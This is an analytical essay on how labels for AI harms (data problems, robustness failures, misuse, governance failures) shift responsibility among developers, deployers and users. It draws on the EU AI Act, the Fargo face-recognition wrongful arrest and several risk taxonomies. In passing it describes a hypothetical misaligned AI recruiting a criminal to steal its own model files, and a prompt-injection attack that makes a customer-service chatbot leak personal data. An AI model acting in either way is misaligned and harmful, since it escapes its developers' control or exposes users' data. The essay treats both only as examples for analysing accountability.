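# How the category given to an AI risk shifts responsibility among developers, deployers and users

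## The parties, the four categories and the meanings of "responsible"

Regulators, companies and researchers sort AI harms into categories. Four are common: data problems, robustness failures (the system errs on unusual or hostile inputs), misuse, and governance failures (rules or oversight were missing). The category affects who people think should have prevented the harm, whether the firm that built the system, the organisation that deployed it, the person who used it or whoever should have supervised them. In the European Union, the category also matters legally, because the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, gives different duties to different parties.

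In July 2025 US marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, because face-recognition software had matched her to a photo ID that a bank-fraud suspect used in North Dakota. She had never been to the state. She spent five months in jail according to A&E (2026), or six according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

Someone who classifies this as a data problem will ask which pictures went into the search. Police in West Fargo had run the ID photo through Clearview AI, a search tool built on billions of images, many scraped from the internet, and police in neighbouring Fargo relied on the result. West Fargo had not sent the surveillance photos, according to WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence*, and police assumed that the ID was the one from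 Fargo's own incident. On this reading, the officers who put the evidence together are at fault.

Calling the case a robustness failure shifts attention to Clearview, whose software put forward the wrong woman. Clearview can respond that the police misused its results. The technology site Tom's Hardware reported that the company makes police agencies acknowledge that its results "are indicative and not definitive" and need further research. If so, the investigator who treated a lead as an identification is at fault.

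The case can also be seen as a governance failure. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, did not restrict face recognition until March 2026, eight months after the arrest. Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) lists his directive's five requirements: only criminal investigators may use face recognition, unit commanders must approve each case beforehand, only state or federal bodies may run the search, other departments' systems are off limits, and commanders must track every submission. Anyone who thinks those rules should have existed in 2025 will hold the people who ran the department responsible.

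### The parties

An AI product passes through several parties before it reaches the person it harms. Lawyers and engineers call this sequence a value chain. The table matches each of the usual parties to the nearest role in the AI Act.

| Party | What it does | Role under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model developer | Builds a model that can do many kinds of task and that others can build into products | Provider, once it puts the model on the market |
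| System developer | Builds a finished product, often on another firm's model | Provider, once it markets the system or puts it into service under its own name |
| Infrastructure supplier | Supplies computing power, such as chips or data centres | No separate role |
| Deployer | Uses a system under its own authority, in its work | Deployer |
| User | Operates or prompts the system | No separate role; an employee acts for the deployer |
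| Affected person | Bears the consequences of the output, perhaps without ever having used the system | Within the Act's scope, but not one of its "operators" |

Most of the law's obligations fall on two of these roles. Under Article 3(3), as worded in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a provider is a person, company or public body that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and then markets it, or puts the system into service, under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges money. A retailer that hires a contractor to build a chatbot and launches it under the retailer's brand is therefore the provider, even if it wrote none of the code. The developer and the provider are usually the same firm, but they can be different firms.

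Under Article 3(4), a deployer is any person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except in a personal, non-professional activity. The law firm Heuking (2026) gives the example of a bank that scores borrowers with a system it bought. The exception depends on the activity, so a freelance translator who uses a chatbot for a client's contract and for a personal birthday poem is a deployer only when working on the contract. The Act's rules on misuse govern the consequences of excluding personal use. EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) but left both definitions unchanged, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* confirms.

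One firm can be both a provider and a deployer. Heuking notes that a company that builds a system purely for its own staff is a provider, because "putting into service" covers a developer's own use. The company is also a deployer once its staff start using the system, and it then has the duties of both roles, according to *Recital 83* of the Act's explanatory preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A deployer can also become a provider after buying a system. According to the Austrian regulator RTR's *Actors*, this happens when the deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

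The AI Act uses the word "user" without defining it, as RTR points out, and does not include users among the actors to whom it assigns a role. In a catalogue of AI risks and actors from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the broad category *AI User* covers anyone who uses or relies on a system without significantly modifying it. One example is a business that uses a transcription service, which the Act would class as a deployer. Two people who agree that "the user" was at fault may therefore mean different parties, one the company and the other the clerk who works for it.

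The AI Act has no force in North Dakota, but the Fargo case shows that these terms can be hard to apply. Clearview is the system developer, Lipps is the affected person, and West Fargo's police, who bought the tool and ran the search, are the deployer. Lipps has sued the city of Fargo, whose police only relied on the result. The Fargo police fit MIT's definition of a user, but it is a stretch to say that they used the system under their own authority.

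Knowledge is also spread unevenly along the chain. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, observe that developers of general-purpose models usually have more technical expertise and resources, while system providers and deployers are better placed to understand the setting in which people use the product. Each party can then say, often truthfully, that it lacked information another party had.

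### The categories

A data problem is a harm that can be traced to the data used to train, test or run a system. Stability AI's image generator produced pictures with the watermark of the photo agency Getty Images because the company had trained it on so many Getty pictures. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (Chiodo, 2026) recounts that the UK High Court found a limited trade mark infringement. The data in that case came from the developer, while in Fargo the police supplied the picture, so saying only that "the data was bad" doesn't identify whose data it was. The AI Act has separate terms for the two kinds, "training data" and "input data".

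A robustness failure occurs when a system errs or breaks on unusual or hostile input. Police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon in August 2024 after a sheriff's office employee ran grainy surveillance photos through a face-recognition program. The program returned Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles from the scene, as a possible match, according to the ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group. A grainy photo is also bad input data, so the same arrest could go in the first category. The choice depends on what the person classifying the arrest expects of the software. If a good system should cope with poor images or refuse them, the developer fell short. Otherwise, the employee should not have run the photo.

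Misuse means using a system for something other than its *intended purpose*. Under the AI Act, the provider specifies that purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The Act also has the narrower idea of *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which covers departures from the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Misuse does not require ill intent. Zibolski told reporters that he had found no "malicious or intentional conduct" in the Lipps investigation, and that the errors were perhaps due to "a lack of knowledge" or an oversight, according to KFGO (2026), a local radio station.

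Other officers have done the same. Tom's Hardware cites a January 2025 *Washington Post* investigation that found at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after a possible face-recognition match. In every case, investigators had skipped basic steps, such as checking an alibi. This is misuse in the ordinary sense, because it goes against the vendor's instructions. But the longer this pattern continues, the harder it becomes for a developer to call the next case unforeseeable.

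A governance failure is a harm that comes from missing rules, oversight or monitoring, whether within an organisation or by the state. In the standard example, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in March 2018. Chiodo describes a poor safety culture at Uber, which relied on a lone safety driver to sit ready with her hands near the wheel for long stretches when she had nothing to do.

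But the crash fits the other three categories just as well. According to Chiodo, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It spent the next 4.1 seconds classing her as another vehicle, a bicycle or something else, because it had learned to recognise pedestrians only at crossings and she was crossing elsewhere. One could call that a data problem, if the cause was the data the software learned from, or a robustness failure, since the software could not handle a person crossing mid-road. The driver's first warning came 0.2 seconds before impact. She had been looking down for almost six seconds, allegedly at her phone, and a critic could fairly call that misuse of a system that required her attention.

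These descriptions can all be true at once because they answer different questions. "Data" and "robustness" describe what failed, "misuse" concerns who acted, and "governance" concerns who should have been watching. An investigator who picks only one may have the facts right but has not asked the other two questions.

### Causing, having a duty, deserving blame, paying

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart separated several senses of "responsible", and *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts four of them to AI: having caused a harm, having duties that come with a role (such as a duty to prevent the harm), being morally responsible (deserving blame), and being legally liable (having to pay for the harm or face punishment).

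Causing is the loosest of these meanings. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome, even if it was not the main cause. So many things pass this test in the Fargo case that causation alone cannot show who was to blame. The software returned a match, the police acted on it, the county prosecutor's office applied for the arrest warrant, and a judge agreed that there was probable cause. Her attempt to contest extradition also lengthened her stay in jail, as the legal website FindLaw points out.

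A duty belongs to a role before anything goes wrong. Fargo's unit commanders, for example, now have a duty to approve each search. Blame is assigned afterwards, and Porter and colleagues set a higher bar for it. The party must have been a cause of the outcome, had a real choice, been able to foresee the consequences, and fallen short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. Chiodo writes that the person whose job it was to stop something going wrong is not always the one who is accountable when it does.

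Separate rules determine who must pay. Porter and colleagues treat causation and a legal duty as necessary but not sufficient for liability. Causation is not always necessary, however. *What's my role?* (2024), a study of safety-critical AI, states that a party can be "held vicariously responsible without causal contribution". The familiar example is an employer who pays for an employee's wrong.

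The four senses of "responsible" did not all apply to the same party after Herzberg's death. Uber's engineering failures were among the causes, and Uber had duties as the company running the test. Porter and colleagues write that only the safety driver was criminally liable, since she pleaded guilty to endangerment and Uber was not charged. A decision not to charge a company is not a finding that it did nothing wrong, so Chiodo goes too far in describing Uber as "completely exonerated".

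In the Lipps case, these meanings of "responsible" still do not coincide. Zibolski said that his department had made errors "for sure", but MPR News (2026) reported that he did not apologise to Lipps because the investigation was still active, and KFGO reported that there might be no disciplinary action. *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026) names the city and the investigator as defendants, but not Clearview, whose software made the match. In early December 2026, Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026) reported that the city had asked a federal judge to dismiss the case.

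People easily confuse these senses, and some institutions try to prevent this by discouraging certain words. Porter and colleagues cite NHS England guidance that advises investigators of patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" altogether, because people link it so closely with blame and liability. The guidance assumes that a word can shift blame even when the facts don't change. It is an open question whether an AI risk label itself shifts responsibility or only describes facts that would have shifted it anyway.

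In Fargo, the word "misuse" counts against the detective, but so does the bare statement that he relied on a match that the vendor itself calls indicative. A judge who had never heard the word might reach the same result from that statement alone, in which case the label had no effect. The label has its own effect if two people with the same facts but different labels hold different parties responsible, or if a law ties a duty to the category, so that a provider can change its duties by rewording its product's intended purpose. The answer may also differ between the four senses of "responsible", since a label could change whom the public blames without changing who pays.

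## How risk taxonomies build in an answer about who is responsible

A risk taxonomy sorts the ways AI can cause harm into categories and defines each one. It is usually meant to help people compare risks and choose precautions, not to settle who was at fault. But it is hard to define a kind of harm without mentioning who or what causes it, and different teams mention different parties.

Two taxonomies can assign responsibility for fake sexual images of real people differently without any dispute about the facts. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) puts the creation of humiliating or sexual imagery under "Malicious actors & misuse", next to fraud and blackmail, which makes the person who requested the image responsible. *ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), a taxonomy for India, classes a user's malicious deepfake as a safety risk that comes from the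 system's design, because it treats the missing safeguards as the root cause. This makes the firm that built the generator responsible.

As a rule of thumb, Aggarwal and colleagues count a harm as a safety risk if a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce it. A developer can nearly always add another filter, so the rule covers most misuse. They make an exception for harm that the designers intended, such as an army's deliberate use of autonomous weapons, because the system is then performing as designed.

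### Four steps from a label to a party

Readers infer that the user or the developer is to blame, although neither team writes this. They can reach that conclusion in four steps.

Risk taxonomies first imply an actor through their labels. "Misuse" implies a user, while "robustness failure" refers only to the system. Labels also imply intent, as when "malicious" suggests guilt and "malfunction" suggests an accident. They also place the risk at a point in the system's life cycle. Poor training data belongs to the period before release, when the developer and its suppliers had control, whereas misuse happens later, while a user is operating the system. Finally, a label implies a remedy, which usually only some parties can apply. Retraining a model requires access to the model itself, a deployer can require a second check of every result, and only a legislature can pass a law.

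The steps need not all lead to the same party. With the fake image, the actor, the intent and the moment lead to the user, but the remedy leads to the developer, because people who make such images will not install safeguards to stop themselves. The MIT category is named for the actor, while Aggarwal and colleagues classify by the remedy. Both classifications can be right, since the actor and the intent mostly concern who caused a harm and deserves blame, while the moment and the remedy concern who had a duty to prevent it.

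### The causal codes in the MIT repository

Slattery and colleagues, most of them at MIT or the University of Queensland, collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier documents. Where they had enough information, they gave each risk three causal codes, which correspond to the first three steps:

- *Entity* is "human", "AI" or "other", according to whose decision or action causes the risk.
- *Intent* is "intentional" if the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal and "unintentional" if it is an unexpected one. Unclear cases are "other".
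- *Timing* is before deployment, after deployment or "other". Deployment begins when end users, and not just developers, are using the product.

The coders recorded the cause that the original document gave for each risk, keeping as close as they could to its wording. They did not investigate whether that was the actual cause, so their totals are evidence of how people write about AI risk. The documents attribute 42% of risks to AI and 38% to humans. They place 62% of risks after deployment and 13% before it.

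A separate classification sorts the same risks by type of harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The table combines both classifications for eight of the subdomains.

| Subdomain | Human | AI | Other | Intentional | Unintentional | Most common pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 72% | 11% | 17% | 89% | 0% | Human, intentional (68%) |
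| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 76% | 14% | 10% | 85% | 3% | Human, intentional (75%) |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 81% | 6% | 13% | 82% | 1% | Human, intentional (77%) |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 13% | 71% | 16% | 2% | 78% | AI, unintentional (64%) |
| False or misleading information | 4% | 87% | 9% | 9% | 58% | AI, unintentional (55%) |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 18% | 66% | 16% | 5% | 72% | AI, unintentional (50%) |
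| Overreliance and unsafe use | 45% | 23% | 32% | 12% | 58% | Human, unintentional (38%) |
| Governance failure | 55% | 17% | 28% | 3% | 53% | Human, unintentional (34%) |

The first three rows make up the misuse domain. In all three, a person causes the harm on purpose and, in about nine cases out of ten, after release.

For discrimination and false information, the documents mostly present the AI as the cause and the harm as unintentional. Naming the AI as the cause can hide another party's role. In their longer description of discrimination, Slattery and colleagues write that people program AI systems, supply the training data and decide how to process it. Those people mostly work for developers and their suppliers, yet 71% of the discrimination risks have "AI" as their entity. The coding guide contains two descriptions that could fit the same product but would be coded differently. It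 gives the choice of poor training data as an example of a human cause. Elsewhere it mentions an AI system that inadvertently develops biases because its training data are incomplete, and a coder who followed that wording would record the AI as the cause.

No court can order an AI system to pay damages, so the code "AI" leaves the reader to infer which person or firm is responsible. The developer is the obvious candidate, but a reader can accept the code without thinking of the developer or anyone else.

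The code "human" is vague in a different way. It covers poor choices of training data, malicious design and improper use, so it can mean a careless developer, a malicious one or a user. The timing code helps a little, because a person who causes a risk before deployment is usually a developer, but only about one risk in twenty is coded as both human and pre-deployment.

Classifying attacks on AI systems also tends to leave out the developer. The documents attribute 78% of these security risks to humans and describe 75% as intentional, since they tend to start with the attacker. The attacker may have exploited a flaw in the design or in a supplier's software, but the codes can't also record who left it there.

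The documents attribute overreliance and governance failure to a mix of causes. Slattery and colleagues suggest that writers disagree more about such risks, or that the risks are more complex. The wrongful arrest of Angela Lipps, for example, could be classified as overreliance, and a coder could then attribute it to the police who trusted the match, the software that returned it, or the combination. Governance failure is the only subdomain whose cause the documents most often place before deployment (40%, against 28% after). Its definition concerns regulation and oversight that fail to keep pace with AI, so the category places responsibility mainly on the state and other institutions.

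None of the 24 subdomains is for data problems. Data appears as a cause within other subdomains, for instance when noisy training data leads a model to give false information. Someone who sees a harm as a data problem therefore has to classify it by its effect, which the documents often attribute to the AI.

### What a single code leaves out

Each risk gets only one code for entity, one for intent and one for timing. If a document attributes a risk to people and AI together, the entity is coded as "other". An early draft of the scheme had separate codes for "both" and "unclear", but the coders later cut each list to three options for simplicity and merged the two into "other". This loses information that matters for accountability, because "both" means that more than one party contributed to the harm, while "unclear" means only that the document was vague. A fifth of the coded risks now have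 "other" as their entity, and readers can't tell from the code alone which meaning applies.

The software, the safety driver and the company all played a part in the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, so a coder who knew this would have to enter "other". A coder working from a news story about the driver would enter "human", and one working from an engineering report would enter "AI". All three would probably put the crash before deployment, because only the developer was using the car, even though it happened on a public road.

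The choice of domain also affects who appears responsible. Slattery and colleagues accept that domains overlap and say that AI-generated disinformation belongs under both misinformation and misuse, but they still had to choose the single most relevant domain when coding it. Humans are coded as the cause of 72% of the risks in the disinformation subdomain, but 4% of those under false information. One reviewer coded each risk, with some team discussion, and the team has not formally tested whether outsiders would choose the same codes.

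How risks are coded matters more because other researchers have already used the codes to count incidents and the categories to survey experts. Slattery and colleagues also suggest that regulators could match remedies to the codes, with training requirements for risks that come from human decisions and technical standards for those that come from AI.

The match is rough. About three-fifths of the risks with a human cause are also intentional, and more training will not stop a fraudster. A regulator that followed the suggestion for a biased hiring tool would also write a technical standard if the wording in its source was "the model is biased", but require staff training if it was "the developers chose biased data". If both phrases described the same facts, the wording alone would decide what the regulator demanded, and perhaps from whom.

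### Google DeepMind's four areas

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing harm severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. It groups risks by the precautions that would work against them and names a "key driver" for each group.

| Area | Definition | Key driver |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user intentionally instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | "The user is an adversary" |
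| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | "The AI is an adversary" |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that its outputs will do so | "Real world is complex" |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or systems interact harmfully, and changing just one of them would not have prevented it | "Incentives, culture, etc." |

In this scheme, the developer is mainly the party whose intent is violated. Misuse and misalignment both go against the developer's intent, and in a mistake the developer did not intend the consequences. A company that released a product it knew was dangerous would be hard to place. "Incentives, culture" might cover it, but Shah and colleagues describe structural risks as those where no single agent is at fault.

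Shah and colleagues treat the user as the wrongdoer in misuse, but they give developers nearly all the work of preventing it. They want developers to watch for suspicious use, restrict dangerous abilities to vetted users, guard the model against theft and train it to refuse harmful requests. For mistakes, they recommend more capable systems, automatic checks on the AI's actions, gradual release, and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes. The paper otherwise leaves mistakes and structural risks out of scope. Shah and colleagues think that ordinary safety engineering can deal with most mistakes, and that structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which a developer is badly placed to supply.

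In the ordinary sense, the police in the Lipps case misused face recognition. DeepMind's definition of misuse requires intent to cause harm, which the police did not have, so the case falls outside it. The paper is concerned with much larger harms than Lipps's arrest, but Shah and colleagues write that its four risk areas apply to AI harms in general. The arrest would most naturally count as a mistake, which the paper attributes to the complexity of the world. This classification shifts responsibility away from the detective, although his actions are the same under either definition.

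Shah and colleagues also use "knowingly" so broadly that it can cover a model with a learned, "instinctive" bias. If the bias were against a group of people, the harm could count as misalignment in their scheme, although most of the documents in the MIT repository present discrimination as unintentional.

### Whose intentions count?

The first full *International AI Safety Report*, by 96 experts, appeared in January 2025 and divided the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) summarises these groups as follows. Malicious use covers fake content, manipulation of public opinion, and cyber, biological and chemical attacks. Malfunctions cover unreliability, bias and loss of control. Systemic risks come from widespread deployment and include job losses, market concentration, environmental damage, and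 breaches of privacy and copyright.

Where a taxonomy places copyright also affects who appears responsible. A developer that trains on pictures without permission has made a decision, so a taxonomy could class the result as a data problem caused by that developer. Placing it under "systemic risks" instead presents it as a side effect of the technology's spread.

Dobbe, who works on AI safety at Delft University of Technology, objects to the report's treatment of malfunctions. The report describes serious risks that can arise "even when users have no intention to cause harm", and calls the result unintended. Dobbe finds it unclear whose intentions are supposed to matter. Ordinary users often cannot recognise a malfunction, so it is unrealistic to expect them to prevent the resulting harm, but developers can foresee a kind of malfunction once they know it occurs. Dobbe concludes that those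 who develop or deploy the system are responsible for preventing such harm, and that talk of users' intentions could shift this responsibility to people who lack the knowledge to fulfil it. He links this to what M. C. Elish calls moral crumple zones.

The objection is a debatable reading of that one sentence, because saying that users meant no harm sounds more like excusing them than accusing them. Dobbe writes only that the framing "could be read" as a delegation of responsibility, and he gives no example of a regulator or court that has read it that way.

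His point about foresight is harder to dismiss, and it applies beyond the report he was criticising. One party may foresee a harm that everyone wished to avoid. The MIT codes define "unintentional" as meaning that the outcome was unexpected. If a developer releases a model knowing that it works badly for some groups, the harm is expected and so, by that definition, intentional. Yet 88% of the risks about unequal performance across groups are coded "unintentional". Foresight is one of the usual conditions for blame, but the code does not record who expected what.

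Dobbe also criticises how the report defines an AI system. Its glossary includes one or more models and parts such as interfaces and content filters, but leaves out the people who use the product and the rules they work under. This discourages readers from considering remedies such as bans, staff training or new procedures, which deployers or governments often control. He gives the counterexample of aviation, where AI weather forecasts can be wrong without endangering a flight because crews get real-time measurements and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather. Someone who looked only at the forecasting model would conclude that it was unreliable and call for its developer to fix it.

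Taxonomists can answer that their categories serve to choose remedies and do not assign blame, though none of the teams here was replying to Dobbe. Shah and colleagues state that their four areas are "not a categorization", since the areas overlap and leave gaps. If a misaligned AI recruited a criminal to help it steal its own model files, that would be both misalignment and misuse, and Shah and colleagues would apply the precautions for both. Slattery and colleagues likewise acknowledge that many risks arise from how people and AI interact, and that choosing between "human" and "AI" simplifies this.

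This answer rebuts anyone who infers guilt from a category. It is weaker on duties, because choosing a remedy usually means choosing who has to apply it. A company that files a harm under "mistakes" will look for better engineering, while one that files it under "misuse" will look for ways to keep certain users out. Overlap between categories protects against this only while people consider several categories at once. Shah and colleagues do so when they combine precautions, but the MIT coders could not because their database had room for only one category.

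### Sorting by accountability

Some schemes put accountability first. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies harms to society as a whole with a decision tree, modelled on the fault trees that safety engineers use to trace the possible causes of an accident. An analyst works through up to five questions and stops at the first "no".

1. Is there a unified group, such as a company or an army, that is primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the type is "diffusion of responsibility".
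2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, the harm is "bigger than expected", as when a research prototype finds an unforeseen use.
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk? If not, it is "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend the AI to harm anyone? If not, the type is "willful indifference", for example when a company accepts misinformation as a side effect of profit.
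5. Are the creators mainly acting for a state? A "no" gives "criminal weaponization" and a "yes" gives "state weaponization".

The third and fourth questions separate what people expected from what they wanted, which partly addresses Dobbe's complaint. Under this scheme, a developer that foresaw a harm and carried on counts as indifferent and cannot call the outcome an accident.

But apart from some of the wording about diffusion, the tree concerns only creators. If criminals used a popular chatbot for fraud on a national scale, a coder at MIT would enter "human" and "intentional". An analyst using the tree would instead ask about the company that made the chatbot, because the tree would cover the criminals only if they had built the AI themselves. The company did not intend the fraud, so the analyst would choose "worse than expected" or, if the company foresaw the fraud, "willful indifference".

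One of the stories in the paper is also hard to classify using the first question. Scientists release a free algorithm that can predict whether someone is likely to be arrested. Employers use it to reject applicants, some of whom turn to theft because they cannot find work. The police use it to choose whom to investigate, and the resulting arrests feed back into the predictions. Critch and Russell classify the story as diffusion of responsibility. The scientists look like an identifiable group of creators, so a strict analyst might have gone on to the second question. The diffusion is among the deployers, whose separate decisions make each other's effects worse.

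The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project with contributors from Cisco, Intel and Meta, begins with roles instead of harms. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) divides an AI system into five layers: business use, information, application, platform and model. It assigns eight roles, from data provider to user, to these layers. Each component should have exactly one accountable party, though other parties may be "responsible" for doing some of the work.

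CoSAI gives the example of an attacker who slips instructions into a customer-service chatbot and gets it to reveal personal data. The model's provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to such instructions and for documenting it. The cloud platform is accountable for the barriers that should contain the damage. The application's developer should have checked inputs and kept the chatbot away from personal data, and the organisation that deployed it should have decided which data the chatbot could reach and prepared for incidents. One could plausibly classify this attack as misuse, a robustness failure, a data problem or a governance failure. CoSAI avoids choosing one label by asking, for each layer, which controls failed and who must repair them.

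Who is responsible depends more on how a firm buys its AI than on the kind of harm. If the firm subscribes to a finished application, the application's developer is accountable for the standing instructions that shape the chatbot's behaviour, but if the firm builds on a rented platform, it is accountable for those instructions itself. In either case, the firm is responsible for what users type.

Accountability also shifts as the AI becomes more independent. When a person starts every action, the user or the user's organisation is accountable. When the person only approves plans or supervises, the application's developer is accountable. For agents that act alone, within one domain or across several, the developer and the supplier of the agent platform share accountability. This breaks the rule of one accountable party in the cases where the person in charge is least involved. CoSAI's list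 of the evidence each layer needs also names two parties for three of the five layers.

Police forces would have another difficulty with CoSAI's tables, which have a single column for "End User/Organization", the party accountable for usage policies and for training users. For an incident like the one in Fargo, the tables would place responsibility with the police rather than the vendor, but would not show whether it lay with the detective or with the department that had given him no rules.

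CoSAI limits its work to security and leaves out fairness and false outputs, so its framework contains little about problems such as a biased screening tool that rejects job applicants. It also sets no consequences for a party that fails to meet its responsibilities. Regulation and contracts determine penalties, liability and the duty to put things right, and being "accountable" for a missing safeguard in CoSAI's sense does not by itself make a firm owe anything to the people whose data leaked.

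## Arguments about which party ought to carry a risk

Risk taxonomies suggest which party is responsible for a risk but rarely include reasons for that choice. Philosophers and lawyers have argued directly about who should be responsible, some of them long before chatbots existed. They disagree partly because some ask who deserves blame for a harm, while others ask who should prevent the next one.

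### When nobody seems to be in control

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with the rule for ordinary machines. The operator is responsible for what a machine does as long as it works the way its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. People who burn down their house with a normal candle are responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. The rule is fair because it holds people responsible for what they can control. Operators know from the manual what to expect, so they can decide how to use the machine.

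Matthias argues that learning machines break this rule. He imagines a lift that adjusts itself to a building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which costs a lot of money. No operator told the lift to do this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it because the lift had changed its own settings after installation. Even if the manufacturer knew that 97% of lifts ran close to their best performance, it could not rule out an error by this one. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so its maker has to allow them. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be justly held responsible, which he calls a *responsibility gap*.

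One reply is that the manufacturer still chose to sell a lift whose behaviour nobody could predict. Matthias partly accepts this in a footnote, saying that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He resists the wider conclusion because he thinks society cannot do without learning machines, so there may have been no safer lift to sell. That premise is weak for many products, including face recognition, since police forces solved crimes before they had it.

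Another of Matthias's examples weakens his argument. The designers of a lung-cancer detector tuned it to miss as few cancers as possible, knowing that more healthy people would get a false alarm. Matthias excuses them because they did the best they could and the machine's limits were clear beforehand. The designers may well have chosen rightly, but knowing the limits beforehand is usually a reason to hold someone responsible for a choice, whether or not it was right.

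Alexandra Frye, a consultant on responsible AI, makes a similar objection about deployers in *Black Boxes, Clear Duties*, a post on the Blog of the APA. The deployer typically decides what the system is for, what limits it has, who monitors it and when a person steps in. It also knows in general terms what can go wrong, because it is common knowledge that chatbots make things up and that AI systems struggle with conditions unlike their training data. Frye concludes that deployers have a duty to test and monitor for such failures. If a harm was unforeseeable, she would blame the deployer less but still expect it to repair the damage and compensate the people harmed.

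The responsibility gap is therefore smaller than Matthias claimed. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for one surprising output, but someone can still have had a duty to test the system, and someone can still have to pay compensation. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap seem to cover blame, duty and compensation alike.

In a 1996 essay, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described a different obstacle, the *problem of many hands*, in which so many people each have a little control that it is hard to say who is responsible. One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, explains that when a technician quickly typed a wrong series of commands, the machine released radiation but displayed an error that implied it had not, so the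 technician would give another dose. Several programmers and a chain of managers and executives had a part in the faulty software, which made it hard to see what any one of them had done.

Nissenbaum named three more barriers to accountability, which Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* lists as "bugs", the use of the computer as a scapegoat, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies all four barriers to machine learning and discusses how to weaken them. A developer who calls a failure a "bug" presents it as something that all software has, and so as nobody's fault in particular. The label "robustness failure" can have the same effect.

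Even when many people contribute to a system, each still has a duty to do their own part properly. Victims also do not always have to identify the programmer at fault. Patients and families brought numerous lawsuits against the Therac-25's manufacturer, and by the time the accidents became widely known, months of inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. When the contributors all work for one firm, the difficulty is mainly for anyone who wants to punish individuals. The problem is worse in an AI value chain, where the contributors work for different firms and each firm can blame the others.

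### Blame that lands on the nearest person

Elish noticed that when responsibility is unclear, people often assign it quickly and wrongly. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator with little control takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The plane lost lift and fell into the Atlantic just over four minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. The official report listed several causes, including training and how the aircraft gave feedback to its crew, but American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice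 up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane.

The rules for certifying autopilots made it easier to blame the crew. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even though decades of research show that people handle sudden takeovers badly. If a takeover fails, only the pilot can be said to have malfunctioned, so the category determines in advance who will be at fault.

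Elish found the same pattern after the Uber crash in Arizona. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, without ruling out charges against the safety driver. Two months later, a preliminary report by federal investigators described the software failures. Uber's self-driving mode had also switched off the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time.

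She offers the Therac-25 as a counterexample because in that case the manufacturer got the blame. The technicians could not have known about the fault, the machine clearly did not perform as designed, and the news came out slowly. Crumple zones are more likely when a disaster is sudden and public and the operator seems to have had a chance to stop it. Her evidence is a handful of famous accidents and their headlines, which show that crumple zones occur but not how often. Later experiments address that question.

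A harder problem with the idea is that some operators deserve a good part of the blame. Elish writes that the Air France pilots had enough height and should have had enough knowledge to recover. Calling someone a crumple zone requires knowing how much control they had, and the concept doesn't provide a way to measure that. The Fargo investigator who relied on a face-recognition match had far more than four minutes to check where Angela Lipps had been before a judge approved the warrant, although he looks like a crumple zone at first because he was the nearest human to a faulty result.

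Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, extend the complaint to ordinary users. They cite a study in which AI assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time. They write that OpenAI responds to such errors with a small notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information. The notice leaves the checking to users, while the chatbot's confident tone discourages it. They also worry that blaming individuals draws attention away from regulation, although their evidence comes from debates about climate change.

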